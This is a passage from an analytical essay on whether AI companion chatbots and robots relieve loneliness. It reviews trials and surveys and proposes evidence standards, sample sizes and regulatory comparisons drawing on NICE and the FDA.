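The most favourable evidence covers much shorter periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, reports experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot. The researchers expected feeling heard to explain the relief better than the chatbot's performance would. In a passage quoted by Stanford Social Innovation Review, they limit their claim to momentary loneliness "at the time scales of a day and a week".

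Other trials found similar short-lived relief. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm chatbots improved people's mood after a conversation, but the improvement shrank by about 0.12 points per session, or 2.3 points over the month. In a trial reported by UBC Psychology, a chatbot seemed to ease students' negative mood without lowering their loneliness.

A short-lived benefit is consistent with a null result after a month, because the two results cover different periods. Suppose a woman rates her loneliness from 0 to 100 during every waking hour, and a chat each evening lowers her rating by 10 points for one hour. Researchers who ask her before and after the chat will find a real 10-point improvement. But she is awake for 112 hours a week and the chat helps for 7 of them, so her weekly average falls by 70/112, or about 0.6 points. A questionnaire about the past month would not pick that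 up.

The chats may also replace other things in her week. Suppose she used to ring her sister twice a week, and each call lowered her loneliness by 10 points for three hours. If the evening chats replace the calls, she gains 70 point-hours of relief a week and loses 60. If she used to ring three times a week, she loses 90 and is lonelier on average than before, although every chat still makes her feel better. The before-and-after ratings would be the same in all of these cases.

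An hour of relief is still valuable. For someone who cannot sleep at three in the morning and has nobody to call, it may be all she wants, as it was for the frightened hospital patients who held PARO. But short-term relief is not enough to support a company's claim that its chatbot cures loneliness, which requires evidence that users are less lonely over months.

### A year of surveys

No trial has randomly assigned people to use a chatbot for a year, so the longer-term evidence comes from following people who chose whether to use one. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. People who turned to chatbots for company were later somewhat lonelier, and lonelier people later turned to chatbots more. In 404 Media,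 Folk describes both effects as small and compares chatbots to "social junk food".

Repeated surveys improve on a single one because they show which change came first. If a person's chatbot use rises in March and her loneliness rises in June, the increase in loneliness did not cause the earlier increase in use. But something else may have caused both. A woman whose marriage is failing may start confiding in a chatbot in March and move out in May, and she would be lonelier by June even without the chatbot. PsyPost notes that the design does not allow definite conclusions about cause and that all the answers were self-reports.

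*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Character.AI changed its rules for under-18s during the study. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who did had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this loss of human contact mainly explains the link between chatbots and lower well-being.

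Their figures support a weaker conclusion. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity of use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 more well-being. The association through human contact is therefore −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02. The association that remains after accounting for contact is larger, at −0.06, though not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), so contact accounts for less than a third of the total. All of these associations are very small.

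The order of events is uncertain here too, because the researchers measured human contact, well-being and current chatbot use in the same follow-up survey. A man who moves to a new city may lose his friends, become unhappy and talk to a chatbot in the evenings because he has nobody else. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being at the start and corrected for the 63% who did not answer again, but no correction can account for events during the year that nobody asked about.

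### The people users stop seeing

Researchers can test displacement more directly by taking the chatbot away from a random subset of its users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 regular ChatGPT users. They asked 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and recorded messages sent from other devices.

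People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations (*p* = 0.03), and saw more people in person. Mood and general well-being did not differ between the groups. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The Osaka participants, by contrast, became lonelier after researchers took their robots away.

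The Osaka group gave up robots that were there for company, whereas 84% of the ChatGPT users said they mainly used it to get things done. Only about 3% of the ChatGPT conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without ChatGPT they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues. An assistant may displace small exchanges like these even when people don't turn to it for friendship.

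The effect is small and not very secure. On the 20-to-80 loneliness scale, 0.10 standard deviations is about one point. Participants knew what they had given up. Those who went without AI for two weeks received a bonus of $80 instead of $5.71, which probably explains why 86% of them completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the others. If the people who left would have improved more than those who stayed, the missing answers would exaggerate the benefit of going without AI. By a rough calculation, the people who left would need to have improved by about 0.85 standard deviations more to cancel the effect completely, which is unlikely. But the confidence interval ends so close to zero that a difference of about 0.1 would make the result non-significant.

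Another finding does not fit well with the idea that ChatGPT displaces human contact. If it did, the people who used it longest each day should have gained most from stopping, but they did not. People with older accounts did gain more, perhaps because their habits had had more time to change. The trial also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week. People deeply attached to a companion chatbot would probably refuse, and they are the ones who might be hurt by losing it.

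The next table shows how the studies measured contact with other people.

| Study | Measure of human contact | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Satisfaction with friends, family and social life | No significant difference between chatbot and word games |
| Fang and colleagues | Contact with family and friends | Lower among heavier users, who were not randomly assigned to use it more |
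| Kirk and colleagues | Six questions about social ties, merged with loneliness | No significant difference between warm and cold chatbots |
| Zhang and colleagues | Time spent with people in person | Lower among heavier users, who were not randomly assigned to use it more |
| Zhao and colleagues | Number of people seen in person | Higher after two weeks without AI |

Kirk and colleagues combined loneliness and social ties into one score because the two tend to go together. If a companion eased loneliness while its user saw fewer friends, one half of the score would improve and the other would worsen, and the total might not change. Measures of satisfaction have a related problem, because a person may be content with friends she now seldom sees.

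A trial that measures only loneliness can miss a companion displacing human contact. It would probably count the woman in Elmira who skipped bingo for ElliQ as a success. Loneliness may also change faster than social contact does, since a person can feel better after one conversation but take months to lose touch with a friend.

People's preferences may give an earlier warning. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a 28-day trial of ChatGPT with the same nine conditions as Fang and colleagues' trial, asked people whether they would take a personal problem to an AI, a human or both. According to its full title, the support shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose it. Kirk and colleagues found a similar shift towards AI companionship among people who had talked to the warm chatbots. A change in stated preference doesn't show that people have lost friendships,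 and most may go on confiding in both humans and AI. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to count how often participants see and speak to other people, for longer than a month.

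## What a credible evidence standard would require

A company that tests its own companion can choose the measurement scale, the comparison group, the rater and when the study ends. Trials of robots and chatbots show how each of these choices can create an apparent benefit, often without any intent to mislead. A credible standard would require that the choices be fixed in advance, or made by people with nothing to gain, before a company may claim that its product helps its users.

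### Nine requirements

The seller should begin by stating what benefit it claims, for whom and for how long. "Reduces loneliness" could mean that a student feels better for an hour or that a widow is less lonely all year. A testable claim would be that people over 70 who live alone are less lonely after six months with the robot than they would have been without it. If the benefit goes mainly to staff, the seller should say so, because a fall in a resident's agitation score sometimes makes the staff's work easier without helping the resident much.

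Researchers should then register one primary outcome before they enrol anyone. They should specify the version of the scale, the rater, the date, the groups being compared and the smallest difference that matters. In the Australian PARO trial, the registered measure of agitation showed no significant difference, and the favourable result came from videos that the register listed as a measure of engagement. The Cornish researchers took their threshold from a different version of the questionnaire they used. Researchers should also set two thresholds, one for the difference between group averages and one for improvement in a single person. On the full CMAI, these could be 4 points between groups and 11 points for one resident.

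Trials need an active control as well as a usual-care group, because much of PARO's advantage over usual care on video also appeared with a seal whose robotic features were disabled. The active control should give people the same visits, the same novelty and as much of the same object as possible. The usual-care group is for buyers whose only alternative is to buy nothing. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to the disabled seal may be a deliberately cold version of the same model. If a company presents its chatbot as a substitute for human company, one group should get a little human company, as the students who texted a stranger did.

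At least two independent sources should rate the outcome, and one of them should not know who had the companion. If nurses like the robot seal and rate its users slightly leniently, they can produce an apparent benefit as large as the one in the pooled trials. To blind the ratings of agitation, researchers can film every group when no seal is in the room and send the films to outside coders. Staff can rate the rest of the day. Loneliness is harder to rate blind because only the person who feels it can report it. Researchers can at least avoid telling participants which version of a chatbot they expect to help, and can add a measure that doesn't depend on opinion, such as the number of calls a person makes.

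The protocol should also name the source of data that will determine the result. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two measures, and their errors are independent, it has only a 64% chance of detecting the effect on both. It is simpler to base the result on the blinded ratings and report the other measures in full.

Researchers should assess users several times over at least six months, and continue for two months after the companion is removed. The six-month minimum is a judgement, based on household robots whose users' opinions fell and then recovered over that time. The effect of removal needs its own randomised test. At month six, researchers can randomly assign half the people who have the companion to return it and half to keep it for two more months, then compare the groups. The Osaka trial could not isolate the effect of losing the robot because every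 participant lost it. This test suits trials in which researchers would have to collect the devices anyway, since it would be hard to justify taking away someone's companion only to measure the effect.

Trials should measure harms, and also how much time users spend with other people. PARO made a few residents angry, and a woman in Elmira gave up bingo to stay in with ElliQ. Haltaufderheide and colleagues conclude in their review that such devices can have negative effects on certain groups of users. Researchers can count visits, calls, outings and the minutes staff spend with each resident. Any trial of practical size will miss rare harms. If none of 394 users has a serious reaction, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 394, or 0.76%. Among a million chatbot users, that would be 7,600 people, so companies have to keep looking for harm after launch.

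If researchers randomise care homes, their analysis has to account for residents sharing a home. Researchers should also publish the intracluster correlation (ICC), because the next team needs it to plan a trial.

The results should account for everyone who enrolled, including users who did not answer a survey and residents who died, as many did in the Cornish trial. Researchers should report how many people left each group, when and why, and calculate how badly the missing people would have had to fare to cancel the effect.

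Finally, the seller should not run the trial. It can pay for the work or lend the devices, as PARO's inventor lent five seals to the Australian researchers. But people with no stake in the result should recruit the participants, collect the answers, analyze the data and decide whether to publish. Intuition Robotics did not meet this standard when it had ElliQ ask users whether ElliQ had helped them.

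### The price of a good trial

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is conventionally considered small, but a trial of agitation should be able to detect it. Liu and colleagues calculated thresholds from half a standard deviation, and these imply that full CMAI scores have a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 23 points, so 0.2 is about 4 points. An average difference that small can come from a large benefit to a minority of residents, and a care home would want to know about that benefit. A trial with 64 people in each group can reliably detect a difference of 0.5, but would miss a difference of 0.2 about four times in five.

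The rule of 16/*d*² people per group, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d*, is a rounded form of

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

With *d* at 0.2, this gives 392 residents per group, and a more exact calculation gives 394. If researchers randomise care homes with 15 participants each, they have to multiply 394 by the design effect, which allows for similarity among residents of the same home. At an ICC of 0.05 the design effect is 1.7, so each group needs 670 residents in 45 homes. The table shows the same calculation for other differences.

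| True difference | People per group, randomised individually | Residents per group, ICC 0.05 | Homes per group, ICC 0.05 | Homes per group, ICC 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 64 | 109 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 176 | 300 | 20 | 37 |
| 0.2 | 394 | 670 | 45 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 1,571 | 2,671 | 179 | 325 |

An ICC of 0.05 may be optimistic. With an ICC of 0.08, the lower of the figures from the two German trials, detecting a difference of 0.2 would take 56 homes per group.

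With three groups (a robot, a disabled robot and usual care), the trial needs 135 homes and about 2,000 residents, nearly five times as many residents as the Australian trial. Deaths increase the number of homes needed further. Donath and colleagues lost about 30% of their participants in six months. If each home enrols 15 residents and 10 or 11 remain, the trial needs 56 homes per group instead of 45.

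Existing studies are far smaller than this. The median comparative study had 25 people and could detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation. A trial with 62 people could detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Trials this small would usually miss an effect of the size most reviews estimate for agitation.

Isolating the effect of the robotics requires an even larger trial. If they account for half of a total effect of 0.2, the trial needs 179 homes per group to detect their share. Nobody is likely to run a trial that large. A more realistic one, with 45 homes per group, could show that the whole package helps, but not whether the electronics contribute. The seller should then claim only that the whole package helps, and a buyer could reasonably try a soft toy first.

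There are cheaper ways to gain precision than adding homes. If researchers measure everyone at the start and adjust for that score, the number of people they need falls by a factor of

1 − *r*²

where *r* is the correlation between first and last scores. At 0.7 the factor is 0.51, so 394 people per group become about 200. In care homes the 45 would fall to about 23, provided the adjustment reduces the differences between homes as much as those within them. Enrolling more residents in the same homes helps much less. At an ICC of 0.05, one home can never provide as much information as 20 independent people, however many residents take part.

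### Matching evidence to the claim

Few sellers would have to meet all nine requirements, because few need to make the strongest claims. The three levels in the table are a proposal drawn from the trials of robots and chatbots, and no regulator uses them.

| Claim | Evidence it should need | Closest existing evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "People enjoy it" | Reactions of everyone who receives an offer, including those who refuse or give up; for people with advanced dementia, films scored for pleasure and distress; a record of harms | PARO residents in Australia, who showed more pleasure on film than residents in usual care |
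| "It relieves loneliness" | A randomised trial with about 400 people in each group, an active control and usual care; a standard loneliness scale for six months and after removal; counts of human contact; researchers independent of the seller | The Tokyo trial, which lasted four weeks, had 68 people in the analysis and used human operators |
| "It treats agitation" | All nine requirements, with at least 45 homes in each group; a record of sedative use; a second trial by a different team | The Australian trial, which found no significant difference on its registered agitation scale |

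The first level needs no comparison group because the claim involves no comparison. A resident who laughs at a robotic cat is enjoying herself, even if a plush cat would have pleased her just as much. But the seller's evidence has to include the people who pushed the cat away, not only those who liked it.

The second level covers claims about effects over months. Someone who claims only that a chatbot cheers people up for an hour needs a randomised comparison over that hour, which is much cheaper. Several of the chatbot experiments come close to meeting that standard. A company goes wrong when it uses evidence for one claim to support the other. New York announced a 95% reduction in loneliness, but its evidence fits the first level.

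The third level includes a second trial because one positive result may be due to chance. In Madrid, the first year's improvement in apathy did not reappear in the second year. Replication is expensive, but a treatment claim can change what doctors prescribe and what carers stop doing.

Care-home managers may also hear that robots both improve users' well-being and free scarce carers for other work, which Haltaufderheide and colleagues call the double-benefit argument. They found little evidence on efficiency, and in that evidence the robots did far worse than plush toys. A seller who makes this argument should measure staff hours in each group and record what staff did with the time saved, because residents may have lost more than they gained if the home used that time to cut a post.

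### What the existing rules cover

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, last updated in 2022) also ties the evidence required to a product's purpose. Tier A covers systems that save staff time or money. Tier B covers messaging, health diaries and general health advice. Tier C covers products that inform or guide care, diagnose a condition or treat one. Only sellers in tier C have to show that their product is effective. For a treatment, they need at least one high-quality experimental or quasi-experimental study, preferably a randomised trial, with a comparison that reflects current care.

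A robot or chatbot sold to treat agitation looks like a tier C product, at least in its purpose. But the framework excludes software embedded in a medical device, which would probably rule out a robot seal sold as a medical device. A companion sold for loneliness is harder to place because it is not a diary or a way to message a carer, and loneliness is not a diagnosis. If evaluators put it in tier B, its seller would need evidence of a successful pilot, which can include a statement from the pilot site. New York could have provided that statement for ElliQ.

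NICE's rules are stronger on what happens after purchase. The seller and the evaluator agree on a plan to track use and performance, including how the seller will report changes to an AI product. For products aimed at vulnerable people, the seller must also describe its safeguards. But the standard on effectiveness does not require a registered primary outcome, a follow-up after the product is removed, or researchers independent of the seller, and it addresses bias only through general checklists. The framework is voluntary. NICE expects the next update to follow reforms by the UK's medical device regulator.

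The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made PARO a Class II device in 2009, eight years before the largest trial of it appeared. That status alone does not show that PARO calms people with dementia. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that the three classes reflect a device's risk and the controls needed to manage that risk. One way to bring a low- or moderate-risk device to market is to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale.

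The same document sets out much stricter expectations for digital devices that treat psychiatric conditions. Trials should have prespecified endpoints that represent clinically meaningful improvement. Because many people in mental health studies improve on a placebo, trials typically need a sham or active control that matches the device in everything except its therapeutic element. The FDA also describes independent checks of the blinding procedures before the main trial begins. Its expectations for the comparison group are stricter than NICE's, but NICE is asking whether a product improves on current care, while the FDA is asking whether its active ingredient works. There is good reason to compare a robot seal with both usual care, to address NICE's question, and a disabled seal, to address the FDA's.

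In November 2025, the FDA's outside advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for major depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), they thought waiting-list groups might not be ideal controls and wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials "over a substantial duration of time". The risks they listed included worsening symptoms, self-harm and unhealthy one-sided attachments to a chatbot that seems human. Most of this matches what the eldercare trials suggest, although the committee was considering a different kind of product.

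But these expectations don't apply to most companions. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets out a separate, lighter policy for low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists claims to promote relaxation or manage stress among the examples. By the November meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI but none for mental health, while millions of people were already confiding in chatbots that no regulator had reviewed.

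This leaves a gap at the middle level of the table. Both bodies allow lighter evidence for products that only promise general well-being but want controlled studies for treatments. Relieving loneliness matters more to users than relaxation, but it may not count as treating a disease. A seller therefore needs very little evidence to claim that a product relieves loneliness.

The FDA has since started to ask how its rules should change. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has no regulatory force. The law firm Covington summarises it in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Risk would depend on how far the software directs or takes an action and on what happens if it is wrong, and the evidence required could increase with the risk. But the paper does not explain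 which products count as devices or how much evidence each level of risk would need. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

Neither framework includes a core outcome set, a short list of outcomes that researchers in a field agree to measure in every trial. Companion research badly needs one. The five trials that Kim and Jeon pooled for quality of life between them used two dementia scales, part of a general health survey and a frailty questionnaire. A sensible core set for companions would have one scale for agitation, one for loneliness, a count of human contact and a standard list of harms. It would not lower nurses' expectations or make trials longer, but it would let small teams combine their results. Fifteen teams that each recruited nine homes, three for each group, would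 together have the 45 homes per group that no single team has recruited.

### Trials and updates

Chatbot makers can object that by the time a six-month trial ends, the product it tested may no longer exist. The objection has merit because companies can change a chatbot far more quickly than a robot seal.

A trial could test the service as people receive it, updates included. The company would keep improving its chatbot during the trial, and the result would describe six months of using that company's product. It wouldn't show which version helped, but users don't choose a version either. The company could also list planned changes in advance. The FDA already allows this through predetermined change control plans, which cover changes that would otherwise need a new application. Such a plan could cover an update that makes replies faster, but one that gives the chatbot a romantic persona or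 has it start conversations changes the companionship itself and should require new evidence.

Adaptive trials, in which researchers change the design as results arrive under rules they set beforehand, can handle bigger changes. Suppose a company wants to compare each of four versions of its chatbot against a word game. Four separate trials, each able to detect a difference of 0.2, would need eight groups of 394, or 3,152 people. A single trial with one shared control group would need five groups, or 1,970 people. The researchers can drop a version that does badly and add a new one when the company releases it. They should compare the new version only with control participants who joined in the same period, because people may be lonelier in December than in June.

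The rules have to be strict because every look at the data is another chance of a false positive. When there is no real benefit, researchers who test five times during a trial and stop as soon as *p* falls below 0.05 will still find one about 14% of the time. Adaptive designs use tighter thresholds at each look to prevent this.

Some critics think that changing systems can't be evaluated properly. In FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, calls the task nearly impossible for an agency with the FDA's resources. Speakers from MIT proposed that companies open their models to outside researchers, who could test them continuously with simulated users. That would be a good way to find out within a day whether an updated model gives dangerous advice to someone in crisis. But simulated users can't lose touch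 with friends, so this testing can't replace a trial that measures loneliness in people.

Chatbot trials also needn't be slow. The trial by Kirk and colleagues, one of the largest, lasted four weeks. At the November meeting, Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth presented Therabot, a generative AI therapist whose users improved strongly in a randomised trial for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Therapy differs from companionship, but the Therabot trial shows that developers can run randomised trials of conversational AI.

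### Pleasures that need no trial

People don't usually ask for a randomised trial of a jigsaw puzzle or a pet budgerigar. If an old man likes his robot dog, demanding evidence that it benefits him can seem interfering, and even disrespectful of his right to choose what he enjoys.

The objection is right about the claim that people enjoy a companion, and the first level of the table requires no trial for that claim. The objection is weaker when someone else pays or chooses. A state that buys a robot with public money has to consider what else the money could do, and a home that offers a robotic seal in place of a visit has made a choice on the resident's behalf. NICE follows a similar principle when it asks for a cost-effectiveness analysis of products that carry a higher financial risk to the health service.

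Someone also has to check claims that a product is harmless. Among the speakers in November, Thomas Hull described Ash, a Slingshot AI chatbot that supports people with stress and relationships, and argued that well-designed wellness products are low-risk and that existing rules are enough. Sneha Dave, who runs an organisation for young patients, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices because teenagers already use them as mental health support. Zuckerman pointed out that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Hull may be right about many of his users, but a product's risk depends on who uses it, and a company can't select the users of a general chatbot the way a care home selects which residents get a robot seal.

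If a standard depends on the seller's claims, a company can avoid the harder tests by promising only enjoyment and letting its users do the rest of the advertising. Regulators have some protection against this. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it, and NICE's definition takes account of how people are likely to use the product. A company whose companion remembers a user's bereavement and asks about it every evening is offering emotional support, even if it advertises only enjoyment. Basic safety duties, such as responding properly to talk of suicide, should apply to every companion regardless of what its seller claims.

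### Help for people who are lonely now

The most serious objection to such a standard is that some people may die before the evidence arrives. Almost a quarter of the residents in the Cornish trial died within five months, so a care-home resident who has to wait two years for good evidence may never get the robot. A three-year wait could also be too long for an isolated woman of 90.

The nine requirements limit what sellers can claim and don't stop anyone from buying a robot. But they could delay access for poorer people, who often get a companion only if a public programme pays, because public programmes want evidence. These programmes can often help people and gather evidence at the same time. They can seldom supply everyone at once, so an agency can draw lots to decide who gets a robot first and compare those people with the ones still waiting, as New York could have done with ElliQ.

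Suppose a care provider plans to put robotic pets in 90 homes, in two batches six months apart. If it draws lots for the first batch, it has 45 homes with the pets and 45 without for half a year, which is the number in the sample-size calculation before any allowance for deaths. No resident waits longer than the delivery schedule already required, and the provider pays extra only for the measurement. It can also equip the homes in several smaller batches, which is the stepped-wedge design the Cornish researchers planned. The analysis then has to separate the effect of the pets from changes over time, because all the homes have them by the end.

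Washington's Medicaid programme could do the same with ElliQ, allocating it by lottery if more people apply than it can serve in the first months. A lottery is also fairer than giving a scarce device to whoever hears about it first. If some applicants are in much greater need, the agency can serve them first and draw lots among the rest.

A randomised roll-out has the faults of a waiting-list control, because the people who wait get no visit or new object and may be disappointed. The provider can reduce the problem cheaply by giving waiting homes a soft toy or waiting individuals a weekly phone call. If the phone calls work as well as the robot, the provider has found another way to help lonely people and can start using it at once.

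Regulators are already moving towards earlier access. The FDA (2026) has chosen the first manufacturer for a pilot called TEMPO, which lets some generative AI devices reach patients before the agency authorises them, according to a Taiwanese news report (康, 2026). Cadence and Limbic are among the companies taking part. In its discussion paper, the FDA also asks whether more uncertainty before launch would be acceptable if companies monitored their products closely afterwards. For companions, the answer depends on how companies monitor them. A company that only follows its own users with questionnaires can't separate the companion's effect from regression to the mean. If it randomly assigns people to start this month or in the autumn, the same questionnaires can show how much of their recovery the companion caused.
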